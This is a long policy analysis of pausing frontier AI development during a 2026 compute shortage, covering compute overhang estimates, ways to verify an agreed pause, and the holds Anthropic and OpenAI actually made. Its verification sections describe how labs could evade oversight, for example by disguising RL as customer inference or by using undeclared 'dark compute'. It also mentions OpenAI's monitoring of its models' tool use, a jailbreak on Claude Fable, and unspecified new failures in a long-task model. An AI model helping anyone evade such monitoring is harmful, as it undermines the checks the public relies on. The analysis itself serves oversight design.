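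GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains the company's reasons for changing its policy. If Anthropic slowed down and others didn't, less responsible developers could take the lead, and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. The old policy also gave it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so could trigger a very expensive pause. Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the new version, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise its commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. He accepts that people could easily get the impression of a firmer promise, and that Anthropic was responsible for this.

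Amodei's later proposals follow the same pattern. In June 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he proposed letting the government block dangerous releases and left stricter limits for later. By September he wanted a slower pace, but the only step Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, committed Anthropic to taking alone was letting outside evaluators work inside the company. Limits on the pace of progress would need the participation of other labs and, in some cases, the government. Anthropic's prospectus takes the same position. The company did later delay a pretraining run without waiting for anyone else, so it is willing to give up some time on its own, but not an unlimited amount.

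Amodei also writes that he believes AI can be built safely, but that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". OpenAI has made a similar commitment, that it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control over the future. Neither company explains what evidence would make it stop, so outsiders can't tell how likely either is to do so.

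Amodei's case against a full pause doesn't fit easily with his hopes for a slowdown. He thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk. But he also says American labs are rarely more than 6–12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so an extra year could use up the whole lead if Chinese labs kept going. His plan depends on Chinese labs slowing down too, through tighter chip controls, less distillation or an agreement.

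Lifland draws a different conclusion from the same problem. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years, far longer than the American lead would allow, so an international agreement is probably necessary. He would have the United States pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate. If China insisted on racing, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without losing. The United States would give up some of its lead before knowing whether China would cooperate, but a short pause would leave most of the lead intact.

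### Do commercial interests explain these positions?

A lab that needs revenue has a reason to argue that it can't stop alone, and the race with China is a convenient argument for Anthropic, which has $900.9 billion of compute to pay for. ChinAI's *Anthropic’s Dogma on US-China AI Competition* compares the company's beliefs about China to religious dogma, held without question. But the measured gap in compute and the estimated gap between models are evidence that doesn't depend on Anthropic's claims.

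Labs can also ask for rules out of self-interest. Bueno de Mesquita points out that companies may support regulation because shared limits reduce the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up with rivals. Scarcity strengthens this motive. OpenAI seems to have more capacity on order than Anthropic, so a limit on labs' research compute would probably restrict OpenAI more. Such a limit could still be a good idea. In the Chicago model, companies keep racing even when they expect the race to do more harm than good, because they would suffer from a rival's catastrophe anyway. A rule that slowed all such companies down would benefit them and everyone else.

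Commenters below StanislavKrym's post defend Anthropic on similar grounds. One argues that Anthropic shouldn't stop alone if AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it first and a 60% chance when someone else does. Another expects that an employee would expose a fake pause. The first argument depends on Anthropic being right that it is safer than its rivals, and every lab has a reason to believe that about itself. If all the labs reason this way, each will keep developing AI to protect the world from the others.

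## Would compute pile up during a pause?

Even if every lab stopped training on the same day, the chips they had already ordered would keep arriving. The first training run after the pause could then be much larger than the last one before it. Critics of pauses call this accumulated compute an overhang. They argue that a pause would delay progress and then speed it up, leaving less time to test and adapt to each new model.

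According to AI Impacts' 2023 essay *Cruxes for overhang*, a pause would lead to faster progress later only if the restriction ended suddenly (or someone evaded it) and the labs could catch up with where they would have been. If they could only resume at their old rate, a year's pause would delay everything by a year.

### The debate of 2023

In February 2023, before the chip shortage, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *Planning for AGI and beyond* that the safest path was to reach artificial general intelligence soon and then progress slowly to more powerful systems. He thought reaching it early would make slow progress more likely because there would be "less of a compute overhang". *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* makes a similar case and warns that a moratorium on large training runs would enlarge the overhang.

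In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a think tank, published an open letter asking all labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter quoted OpenAI's view that leading developers might one day have to limit how fast they increased the compute used for new models. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) said that research and the sale of existing systems could continue.

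Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On the FLI AI-Risk Open Letter*, listed overhang among the reasonable objections but thought six months was too short for it to matter. Labs would keep collecting data and improving their methods, so a GPT-5 trained six months late might be almost six months better. He therefore accepts that labs can catch up and denies only that half a year of compressed progress is dangerous.

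Altman's conduct soon fitted badly with his argument. In early 2024 he tried to raise $7 trillion for AI infrastructure, according to Epoch AI. Obsolete's *Sam Altman's Chip Ambitions Undercut OpenAI's Safety Strategy* makes the criticism that anyone worried about spare compute should be wary of a rapid expansion of chip supply.

### How much would accumulate?

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI's compute grew by a factor of about 2.2 a year. If a lab's supply keeps growing at that rate during a pause of *t* years, the lab resumes with 2.2^*t* times as much compute as it had when the pause began.

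Algorithms would improve too, because a pause in pretraining would let smaller experiments continue. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance has halved roughly every eight months, which is a 2.83-fold gain each year. The gain for small training runs has been only about 1.5-fold a year. The table shows each of these rates multiplied by the growth in compute.

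| Length of pause | Compute alone | With algorithms improving 1.5-fold a year | With algorithms improving 2.83-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six weeks | 1.10 times | 1.15 times | 1.23 times |
| Six months | 1.48 times | 1.8 times | 2.5 times |
| One year | 2.2 times | 3.3 times | 6.2 times |
| Two years | 4.8 times | 11 times | 39 times |

The figures for compute alone may be too low, because the 2.2 comes from OpenAI's spending, which doesn't account for improvements in chips. If those are included, compute grows about 3.3-fold a year, or 82% in six months. More recently, Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

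The figures in the last column are probably too high for a broad pause, because Carlsmith expects algorithms to improve more slowly when researchers have less compute for experiments. A lab that stopped only its pretraining could instead use the freed machines to run more experiments.

These increases look less alarming next to the normal growth of frontier training runs, which had been about fivefold a year, or 2.2-fold every six months. After a six-month pause, a lab that gave its next run the same share of its machines for the same length of time as before could use 48% more compute, equal to about three months of normal growth. As a rough guide, Whitfill and colleagues' test on older open models suggests that this would lengthen the time horizon by about 19%.

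A lab could also give the next run a larger share of its chips. The imaginary lab has 250,000 chips and uses 50,000 of them for pretraining. After a year's pause, it has 550,000. If pretraining still gets a fifth of them, the run has 110,000 chips and is 2.2 times as large. If the lab adds all 300,000 new chips to the original 50,000, the run is seven times as large. But if all the new chips are serving customers the lab won't turn away, the run is no larger than before.

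### Can a lab use all of it at once?

A run seven times as large requires more chips, but engineers also have to find out which methods still work at that size and fix the faults that appear there. AI Impacts argues that a run of 10^28 FLOP would go better if the lab had done one of 10^27 FLOP a year earlier, though nobody knows how much better. A paused lab would also miss some of the revenue, staff and better research tools that progress brings. AI Impacts therefore expects labs to partly catch up after a pause, but can't say how far.

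Whether compute piles up also affects what a lab risks by pausing alone. A lab that can catch up quickly loses little of its lead, but progress speeds up after the pause. If it can't catch up quickly, there is little overhang, but the lab stays behind for longer. Opponents of pauses can worry about both outcomes, but they can't count both in full against the same pause.

Lifland estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which implies that Anthropic would make up almost all of the lost time. Most research continued during that pause, so the estimate is weak evidence about the effects of a complete halt.

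In *Are there examples of overhang for other technologies*, Heninger (2023) searched several hundred graphs of technical progress for an outside interruption followed by a rapid recovery. The closest case he found was the land speed record. Progress on the record stopped in 1939, but engines kept improving because of the war. Car builders couldn't easily buy jet engines until after 1958. From 1963 they broke the record repeatedly for two years, but never quite got back to the old trend.

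Heninger concludes that overhang shouldn't be the default expectation. In a comment published by AI Impacts, a reader objects that progress in most technologies is limited by research on the technology itself, while progress in AI may be limited by compute, which would keep getting cheaper during a pause. This objection is serious in 2026, when labs say compute is what they lack most. The historical record makes a full catch-up seem less likely, but few of the industries in it kept receiving huge deliveries of their main input while they paused.

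### Would the chips keep arriving?

Heninger also argues that a pause would reduce demand for chips. AI is one of the main markets for graphics chips and the only one for Google's TPUs. If investors expected the pause to last, they would move their money elsewhere, and engineers might follow.

This reply is weak for the first year, because labs such as Anthropic have already ordered that year's capacity and must pay for most of it. Lower demand can reduce chip rents much sooner, but lower rents don't stop deliveries already under contract.

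A longer pause would give chipmakers time to react. If compute grew 2.2-fold in the first year, because the labs had already ordered it, but only 1.3-fold in the second (an invented figure), a lab would resume with 2.9 times its old compute, instead of the 4.8 times it would have after two years of 2.2-fold growth. By then, memory makers would have moved some production back to phones and laptops, and reversing that would take time.

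### What scarcity changes

*Against argument from overhang risk* describes a disagreement about what a chip shortage implies. One side takes the shortage as strong evidence against a sharp jump after a pause, since hardware would still limit developers. The other expects it to make a jump more likely, because three more generations of chips could let the same money buy 64 times as much compute after three years. That figure assumes compute per dollar quadruples every year. At the measured growth rate of 49% a year, it would increase about 3.3 times over the same period.

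Both sides are partly right. In 2023 the AI industry could draw on a lot of chip-making capacity outside it. Second Thoughts points out that before ChatGPT, manufacturers were making close to 100 million graphics chips a year, mostly for games, and could shift factories to AI quickly. A lab with enough money could therefore expand fast. By 2026 AI companies had taken over much of that capacity and were using old chips as well as new ones, so money alone could no longer produce a sudden jump in compute.

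When every chip already has a use, a pause leaves few machines idle at first, because waiting customers take the freed chips. But the overhang is all the compute a lab could switch to training, including machines busy serving customers. The jump in training compute after a pause comes from chips that arrive during it, because the 50,000 chips the imaginary lab freed were already available for training beforehand.

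Customers can use some of those as well, though perhaps only for a few months if demand stops growing. If demand keeps growing, customers may use everything, and the lab would have to turn customers away to do a larger training run.

New compute at the small sites that Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking in September 2026 would add little to the possible jump, because pretraining needs large clusters. Fixed contracts with customers would also slow the switch from serving them to training. The chips could still become available for training eventually, and a lab that valued the next model highly enough could limit its customers' usage, as Anthropic already has.

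### Is a faster restart worth it?

A pause can still be worthwhile if labs use the time well. If Anthropic's safety work during its six-week delay succeeds, a training run that is 10% larger seems a minor drawback. The trade-off is harder after a two-year pause. Safety researchers learn most from the newest models, and AI Impacts thinks time for their work is most valuable just before AI becomes very dangerous. A fast restart could leave them with the least time at that stage.

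*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a pause in which researchers learn nothing about safety while compute keeps growing:

*change in risk = risk while waiting − risk avoided after resuming*

While the lab waits, it is still exposed to the dangers of the AI system it already has. Once it resumes, its extra compute takes it through the later stages faster, so it spends less time exposed at each one. In this model, an early pause lowers total risk even if nobody learns anything during it. The risk added by waiting equals the risk avoided later when the pause starts in month 12.8, and a pause that starts after that raises total risk.

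That result assumes that the risk of advancing is proportional to speed, so a lab moving twice as fast faces twice the risk per month for half as many months. If risk rises more steeply than speed, a rapid catch-up could cancel the benefit of the pause, as critics of pauses fear. The model therefore doesn't show that a fast restart is safe.

### Capping training or capping chips

The stock of chips can keep growing under a cap on training, but a cap on chip production would limit that growth. AI Impacts notes that making compute more expensive also avoids creating an overhang.

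A production cap would slow the growth of a lab's chip fleet without stopping it. If the fleet has just grown 2.2-fold in a year, the chips added that year make up 55% of it. If deliveries continue at the same yearly number, the fleet still reaches 2.1 times its current size after two years, compared with 4.8 times under a cap on training alone. Only a complete stop to deliveries would keep the fleet constant (ignoring chips that wear out).

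A production cap also leaves labs free to train on the chips they already have. The imaginary lab could make its next run five times as large by using all 250,000 of its chips. A production cap would also worsen the shortage for customers and safety researchers, who aren't involved in pretraining. A cap on training would avoid that harm, but it would have to be lifted more carefully.

Neither kind of cap stops algorithms from improving. If the compute needed for a given ability halves every eight months, a limit of 10^27 FLOP would have to fall to 10^26 after about 27 months to keep the same ability out of reach. For this reason, Carlsmith suggests limits that become stricter over time.

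Growing compute could also weaken an agreed pause before its planned end. In the main scenario of *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a developer that starts six months behind would need 12 months to catch up if it broke the agreement at the start of the pause, but only 5.74 months if it did so after 24 months of full compliance. The violator would therefore benefit sooner, and the others would have less time to respond.

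AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* discusses a compromise in which the government sets minimum shares of compute for outside customers and safety research. The labs could use the rest to build more capable models. If the customers' share were 100%, this would amount to a pause, and any compute that customers didn't want would stand idle. The stock of compute would still grow, but the government could release it to the labs a few percentage points at a time.

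### Ending a pause gradually

How a restriction ends matters as much as what it restricts. Heninger thinks governments rarely lift bans suddenly and completely. For example, when American scientists ended their temporary halt to some genetic experiments in 1975, strict guidelines replaced it. But a lab's voluntary pause has no such guidelines to replace it, and an international agreement can collapse. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* reports a warning from AI Futures Project that unused compute could lead to very fast progress if an agreement collapsed.

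AI Impacts suggests gradually raising the cap on the size of training runs after a pause. If a two-year pause left labs with 4.8 times their old compute, and regulators then let the largest permitted run grow by half every three months, the cap would rise about fivefold a year, close to the rate of growth before the pause. Labs' compute would keep growing 2.2 times a year, so the cap would take nearly two years to catch up. Developers could test each new model before starting a larger one, as they could have done without the pause.

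Carlsmith prefers to make each step depend on evidence that it is safe, rather than on a set date. That would also weaken the incentive to stockpile chips, because labs that knew when a ban would end would have a reason to have as many as possible ready by then.

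## Does concentrated supply make an agreed pause easier to check and enforce?

Rivals have less to fear from stockpiled chips if they can check what the owner does with them. Checking also affects whether a lab agrees to pause. In the earlier invented example, a lab that paused for six weeks while its rivals continued lost $37.5 billion. If every lab has promised to pause, and this one sees a 10% chance that its rivals are secretly continuing, its expected loss falls to about $3.8 billion. A lab that won't pause alone for fear of losing its lead might accept that smaller expected loss.

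### Few makers and large sites

TSMC makes almost all the logic dies for frontier AI chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory. Inspectors at a few factories could therefore count nearly every chip as it left. The chips then go into large buildings that are hard to hide. Algorithms are much harder to control, because anyone can copy them.

This concentration could outlast the shortage. If the same few companies tripled their output, chips might become plentiful, but inspectors would still have only those companies to watch.

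Scarcity helps enforcement by making cheating expensive. At Morgan Stanley's price of $7.8 million per rack, 50,000 of Nvidia's newest chips cost about $5.4 billion. Scarcity also keeps counting errors smaller. If inspectors lose track of 1% of a million chips, 10,000 are missing, but 1% of five million is 50,000, enough for the imaginary lab's pretraining run. However, scarcity also gives inspectors more to check, because it drives labs into scattered 30-megawatt buildings and keeps old chips in use.

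### Counting chips and watching buildings

Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes three checks on AI training. Chips would occasionally save a snapshot of the model in their memory, labs would keep records proving how they had trained it, and governments would track chip sales so that nobody could secretly stockpile chips.

A chip registry would record who owns each chip and where it is. Inspectors could use it to find a buyer with more chips than its declared sites can hold, but it wouldn't show them what the chips were being used for. It also wouldn't always show who was using them. SpaceX, for example, owns Colossus 1 but rents it to Anthropic. A registry would miss smuggled chips and, unless owners declared them, chips sold before it began. AI Futures Project calls machines outside an agreement's monitoring "dark compute" and wants governments to start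 limiting it now.

No international registry of AI chips exists yet. Chipmakers have sales records, and Epoch AI estimates labs' chip holdings from outside. Amodei wants Congress to pass three bills on chip controls, according to The National's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for AI guardrails and delays Claude update* (2026). The article also reports fears that Nvidia's best chips have reached Beijing. One of the three bills is the Chip Security Act. As introduced in 2025, it would have required exported AI chips to include a way to verify their location.

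Inspectors can use power consumption as a separate check. A cluster of 50,000 of the newest chips needs about 200 megawatts, so it needs a large grid connection or a power plant on site. Satellites can photograph the construction, and utilities know how much power they deliver. Firms such as SemiAnalysis already do some of this monitoring commercially.

Small sites are harder to find by their power use. A lab could split the same cluster among seven 30-megawatt buildings, though this would make training more complicated. Power use also shows only that chips are busy, so a lab that stopped pretraining and used the machines to serve customers might draw about as much electricity as before.

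### Looking at the work itself

An inspector has to examine a lab's workloads to know what it is training. In Shavit's design, the lab would record a model's training data, settings and intermediate versions, and the inspector could rerun parts of the training to check that they produce the saved versions. This could expose a false account of a training run, but it would miss any run on undeclared chips.

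AI Futures Project describes other ways to check workloads: network taps could monitor traffic between machines, and software could produce cryptographic proof of what a machine had run. It thinks a company would struggle to fake the software proofs without physically tampering with its data centres. It says both tools still need development.

On-chip mechanisms could save Shavit's snapshots automatically, or restrict a chip to running models. They would not cover chips that lack them, and an owner who has the hardware might be able to disable them, a risk that is greater when the owner is a government. AI Futures Project considers more robust hardware checks necessary for some kinds of international agreement. It also suggests "inference-only retrofitting", which means altering existing data centres so that they can run models but not train them. Neither the more robust checks nor the retrofitting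 is ready for an agreement that takes effect immediately.

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. According to The Indian Express, they can check whether staff follow the training and security practices the company claims to follow, report incidents and examine unfinished models. They are better placed than a satellite analyst to judge the purpose of a training job, but they can't inspect a site they don't know about, and they depend on the lab for information.

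This method is already partly in use. Anthropic promised such access in September, and OpenAI has since made the same promise. Mowshowitz writes that the labs have let evaluators in but, to protect their intellectual property, haven't given them the full access promised. According to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*, Amodei wants a law requiring embedded evaluators at every frontier company, much like bank supervision.

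Evaluators could also become too friendly with the companies they examine. Anthropic's June 2026 policy framework would require at least one evaluator with no financial ties to the company it examines. It would also have evaluators rated and assigned so that companies couldn't pick the most lenient ones, The Decoder reports.

### Telling training from inference

An inspector watching network traffic could often distinguish pretraining from inference. In pretraining, thousands of chips adjust one model's weights (the numbers that store what it has learned) and constantly share those adjustments. Inference leaves the weights unchanged, and separate groups of chips can serve different customers without much contact.

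Reinforcement learning combines the two, because producing the attempts is inference and only the later adjustment changes the weights.

Suppose a lab takes an existing model that uses 100 billion weights for each token. The model writes a trillion tokens of attempts, and the lab trains it on the best tenth. By a common rule of thumb, generating a token takes about 2 operations per weight, and training on one takes about 6. The chips peak at 10^15 operations per second and reach 5% of that speed when generating and 40% when training. (The model's size, the number of tokens and both percentages are invented.)

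| Stage | Operations | Chip-hours | Share of chip time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating attempts | 2 × 10^23 | 1.1 million | 96% |
| Training on the best tenth | 6 × 10^22 | 42,000 | 4% |

This run looks like serving customers for 96% of its chip time. A thousand chips could do the remaining 4% in less than two days. The two stages can happen in different places, because 100 billion tokens of text take up roughly 400 gigabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

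AI Futures Project points out that a lab could pay an outside company to generate and grade the attempts. The lab would appear to be serving a customer but would get training data back. The group therefore proposes forbidding labs from buying AI-generated data or training on data from serving customers. Auditors would check that the customers were real and that no such data entered training. They would have to trace the data, because measuring the amount of inference wouldn't reveal the violation.

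A lab might train a model up to a legal compute limit, stop, and later continue from the saved version as a "new" run. Regulators could prevent this by adding up all the compute used on a model and its predecessors, but they would need reliable records of which model came from which. They would also have to decide how to count a thousand small experiments that together used as much compute as one banned run. Even if each experiment were harmless, the lab could learn from the combined results how to train a much better model later.

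A pause is easiest to verify if the chips are switched off. AI Futures Project thinks an international pause without preparation might require countries to shut down most of their AI chips temporarily. Outsiders could check much of this through power use, but if a gigawatt earns $20 billion a year, labs would lose about $2.3 billion in sales for each gigawatt shut down for six weeks. Labs short of compute would therefore gain a lot from reliable checks that let them keep serving customers while training stops.

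### Why compute thresholds catch less

Some early rules for frontier AI used training compute to decide which models needed attention. Under the European Union's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to pose a systemic risk. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Donald Trump revoked in January 2025, set its main threshold at 10^26 FLOP (Caputo 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). Large pretraining runs needed scarce chips, so regulators could find the few companies able to do them. They could also roughly predict a model's abilities from its size.

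RL and reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in steps before it answers, weakened that connection. The run in the table uses 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a thirtieth of the European threshold. If regulators add the compute used to train the original model, the total may exceed the threshold, but then they can't use the threshold to tell a small update from a major improvement. Caputo doubts that the European law's wording about "cumulative compute" clearly covers the newer methods.

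Any fixed limit on computing power also becomes looser over time as algorithms improve. The American order had a second threshold for data centres with a capacity of 10^20 operations per second, the equivalent of about 100,000 H100s. A 30-megawatt building with OpenAI's average 2025 hardware would have the computing power of roughly 27,000 H100s, well below that threshold.

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki reports that progress in pretraining accelerated steeply in 2026, which he attributes mostly to long-term research and investment in compute. These results don't support Caputo's earlier expectation that a shortage of good data, among other things, would make pretraining less important. A threshold on pretraining would still cover an important source of capability gains, but not all of them.

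Pachocki would measure progress by perplexity instead. OpenAI reports that the logarithm of perplexity on its internal code was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4 and about 0.76 for a recent model that produced new mathematical results. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability the models assigned to the correct next token rose from 37% to 40% and then 47%.

Perplexity reflects better algorithms as well as larger training runs. For that reason, a METR staff member quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) considers it much better than compute alone, but doubts that it is exactly the right metric. OpenAI admits that labs use different test data and that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. Outsiders can't verify OpenAI's published scores, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη*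 (2026).

### What the proposals would do to a lab's compute

AI Futures Project proposes four ways for the American government to slow frontier AI, two of which use the minimum shares of compute described earlier. A temporary pause would reserve 100% for customers, and a milder rule would reserve 70% for customers and 25% for safety research. Labs would have to publish the code and results of that research, with limited exceptions, so regulators wouldn't need to decide whether each experiment was really about safety. A lab that used its safety compute to improve capabilities would pay for the work and share the benefits with its competitors.

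Another of its options lets labs use a model for AI research only if it finished training at least nine months earlier. The fourth option sets a maximum level of risk and has independent assessors judge whether a lab stays below it. The group gives 1% existential risk per company per month as an example. At that rate, three companies would together reach a 40% risk of disaster in about 17 months. The group acknowledges this limit is enormously high but thinks it could still be extremely difficult to meet.

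*AI 2040: Plan A*, from the same group, describes an agreement between countries that would make all AI research public and retrofit data centres so that they could keep running models but not train them. It also proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" to protect against an overhang if the agreement collapsed.

In summer 2026, employees of frontier labs published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures and the endorsement of OpenAI and Anthropic when Mowshowitz wrote about it in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research, but it didn't ask any lab to slow down yet.

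Amodei proposes making labs wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help build its successors. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait and that safety work would be exempt. Amodei compares the wait to a "control rod" in a nuclear reactor, as quoted in Gupta's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI ‘speed limits’, delays next frontier model*. The proposed wait is much longer than the 14 days Anthropic planned to try on its own.

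If a lab trained such a model every four months (an invented figure), the wait would keep its newest model out of capabilities research for half to three quarters of the time. If the wait were nine months, researchers would work with models two or three generations behind the newest.

Pachocki wants labs to agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements. They wouldn't cross a limit until they met a specific safety goal, such as a better way to monitor models' reasoning. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* describes a flexible limit on superintelligence that could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. InfoCom notes that OpenAI doesn't explain how anyone would enforce the limit.

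The table applies these ideas to the imaginary lab with 250,000 chips, half of which serve customers.

| Proposal | Effect on the lab's chips |
|---|---|
| AI Futures Project: 100% for customers | All 250,000 serve customers or stand idle |
| AI Futures Project: 70% for customers, 25% for safety | 175,000 for customers, 62,500 for safety, 12,500 for anything else |
| AI Futures Project: nine-month-old models | No fixed change; AI research uses older models |
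| AI Futures Project: risk limit | Depends on the assessors' judgement |
| AI 2040: Plan A | Retrofitted chips can run models but not train them |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | None for now |
| Amodei: 60–90 days | No fixed change; the newest model can do safety work or serve customers |
| Pachocki: perplexity limit | Up to 50,000 pretraining chips need other work once the lab reaches the limit |
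| OpenAI: moving limit | Unknown until someone defines the limit |

The 70% rule would require Anthropic to roughly double the share of its compute that serves paying and free users, which was at most 34% in the first half of 2026. Even with customers waiting, Anthropic might not be able to sell all of the added capacity at current prices.

Amodei would also let regulators block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed a threshold without matching improvements in safety. Diario TI reports that he prefers this to a cap on compute but gives no values for the thresholds. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have gone much further and proposed a permanent ban on superintelligent AI, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). A ban based on capabilities could stop a training run of any size, but regulators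 would need to predict the model's capabilities before the lab finished training it.

### China, secrecy and regulators' power

An American law can't make Chinese labs stop. AI Futures Project estimates that China would catch up in about a year if the United States halted completely, so a domestic slowdown could gain about a year at most, while an international agreement could gain years or even decades. The group still favours starting with a domestic slowdown because the United States could speed up again if China came close to taking the lead.

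Concentrated supply helps less with China. Nvidia's sales records don't show how many chips Chinese companies make for themselves, and a government can protect a secret site better than a company can. Amodei recognises that democratic governments would struggle to verify whether authoritarian states were complying, according to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*. In June, Anthropic suggested arms-control agreements on intermediate-range nuclear missiles as a loose model, Scientific American reports. Inspectors can count missiles, but they couldn't tell whether a lab was training a model just by counting its chips.

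China also has reasons to distrust the American proposals. Amodei calls for cooperation, but also for tighter limits on China's access to chips and foreign data centres. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the state newspaper *Global Times* called Amodei's September plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Trump rejected a slowdown too, saying that "whoever wins AI wins". Better monitoring could make an agreement more attractive to both governments, but it wouldn't guarantee that either wants one.

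Monitoring could also expose trade secrets. OpenAI hesitated to publish its perplexity scores because they help competitors judge its position. If labs had to publish all their safety experiments, they might avoid using their real production code, which would make the experiments less useful. AI Futures Project would let auditors approve exceptions. It also warns that network taps could compromise customers' privacy, although technical safeguards may reduce that risk.

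AI Futures Project prefers risk limits in principle, because they reward a lab for choosing a safer method rather than just slowing it down. But risk limits give regulators more power, because assessors have to use judgement, and a hostile government could abuse that to punish a company it disliked. A fixed share of compute applies equally to every lab, and bribery would be easier to detect. For a first agreement, that simplicity may matter more than rewarding the best safety work.

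Many of the institutions needed for these rules don't exist yet. OpenAI has asked Congress for mandatory testing, independent assessment and incident reporting (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). But *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) points out that OpenAI's June framework specified limits on state laws in far more detail than the measurements and assessors the federal rules would need. Amodei would let states pass stricter laws and keep companies liable for harm even when they followed the federal rules.

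Mowshowitz supports both positions but suspects that a determined company could game required risk reports. A reliable chip count would at least give inspectors something to compare with a company's own account.

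## What did the labs do when they paused in 2026?

Anthropic and OpenAI both slowed parts of their work in 2026 while they were short of compute. Their choices are therefore the best evidence available on whether scarcity keeps a lab from pausing. No inspector counted chips during these pauses, and almost everything outsiders know about them comes from the two companies.

| When in 2026 | Lab | What it stopped or held back | For how long |
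|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | General release of Mythos | About four months |
| August | OpenAI | RL on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| August | OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Summer | Anthropic | Higher-risk RL | Several weeks |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | RL and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days |
| From late September | OpenAI | Public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | No end date |
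| November to January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks |
| November onwards | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Until it gets better at detecting misuse |

### Mythos, February to June

The longest hold delayed a release rather than training. Anthropic kept Mythos from general release for about four months, and in April it called the model too dangerous for the public. An unauthorised group got access on the day of that announcement, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's engineers used Mythos during the hold, so the model could still help the company's research while most customers waited.

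Anthropic gave danger as its reason for the hold and didn't mention a lack of chips. But a company without enough chips to serve a large new model to everyone has a second reason to limit access to it, and outsiders can't tell how much each reason mattered. The hold freed no compute, and Anthropic's revenue kept growing. Amodei acknowledged the harm to Anthropic's lead only in October, in a post on X.

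In June the government forced Anthropic to take Claude Fable, another new model, offline. The Trump administration said the model could come back online once Anthropic fixed a jailbreak, a way around its safeguards. Mowshowitz's *AI #173*, written on the seventh day of the hold, argues that this was impossible because the same skill lets a model write secure code and find weaknesses in it. Anthropic didn't choose this hold, so it doesn't show whether the company was willing to pause.

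### OpenAI's August pause

OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: a serious security incident in July and early evidence that OpenAI's next model, Astra, might reach the company's "Critical" level of hacking ability. OpenAI stopped RL for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment while it improved its defences. That wording does not rule out continued pretraining, experiments and RL on other models.

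OpenAI's two-week pause in AI training was the first time it had paused part of its AI development over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). A month earlier, the company had cut off staff access to a model built for long tasks after new kinds of failure appeared, as it explained in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026).

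OpenAI also put its largest planned RL run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Heath (2026) reports in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* that the company moved resources to safety in the meantime. It isn't clear how many chips this included.

Some of the safety work uses a lot of compute and continues after a pause ends. OpenAI began monitoring all RL and evaluations in which its more capable models use tools, and later all of Astra's tool use. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimates this monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used for the inference it covers, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

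In the imaginary lab with 250,000 chips, RL and internal use occupy 40,000. Monitoring all of that work would take up to 8,000 more chips. A two-week RL pause there would idle 20,000 chips, for a total of 40,000 chip-weeks. The monitoring could use ten times as many chip-weeks in a year.

OpenAI's shortage returned quickly. It launched Astra in early September, and by 11 September it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month Pro plan because Astra was using so much compute, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. This halt in sales is the clearest case of scarcity making a lab stop something. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had let its largest RL run go ahead. It apparently preferred turning away new customers to taking all the compute they needed from research, and Anthropic seems to have done the same.

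That same week Altman told employees he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rival labs. A few days later he wrote that pacing did not mean stopping and that it would be "well worth this cost", according to Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*. He said OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before RL training runs that it expects will make a model much more capable. Writing the safety case takes time before each of these runs, even when nobody announces a pause.

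### Anthropic's summer pause

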